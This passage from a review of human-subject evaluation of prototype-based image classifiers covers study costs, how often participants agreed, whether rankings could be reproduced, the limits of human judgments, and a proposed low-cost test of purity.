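But the cost rises quickly when the differences are small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, as they did for ProtoPNet, a comparison of two networks with 50 participants each can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 560 participants per network, or about $1,500 in wages per network. That is affordable for a final comparison but not for every step in a search over training settings like the one by Willard and colleagues.

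How subjective people's judgments are depends on the dataset. When participants in the splitting study sorted patches into two concepts, they agreed with one another 89% of the time on CUB and 87% on cars, but only 50% on pets. Michalski and colleagues suspect that the pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Low agreement can be a useful result, because a prototype that people interpret differently isn't a clear explanation.

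Human rankings can also be reproduced. Davoodi and colleagues ran each test twice, with new image pairs and different answer options. The two rankings of the seven methods correlated at 0.89 for clarity and 0.68 for similarity. An automatic score gives the same number every time for the same network and settings, but changing the backbone can reorder a stability ranking.

Human studies also have limits. A person looking at a box cannot tell whether pixels outside it produced the match, so only an automatic test can detect poor locality. Participants also accepted wrong predictions, which shows that people are too easily convinced. Nearly all the participants were non-experts, though Kim and colleagues say that the ideal study of a bird classifier would involve bird experts. Nguyen and colleagues separately recruited 11 experts, but they specialised in machine learning.

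A direct test of purity or consistency would be cheap by comparison. Researchers could collect ten human answers about each of 200 prototypes with a wide range of scores. At the speed of the participants in the study by Pardyl and colleagues, who answered 42 questions in under nine minutes, the 2,000 answers would take about seven hours and cost about $83 in wages at $12 an hour. With 200 prototypes, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as low as 0.2. Most of the work would be designing the questions and building the interface, and Kim and colleagues published their code partly to reduce that work.
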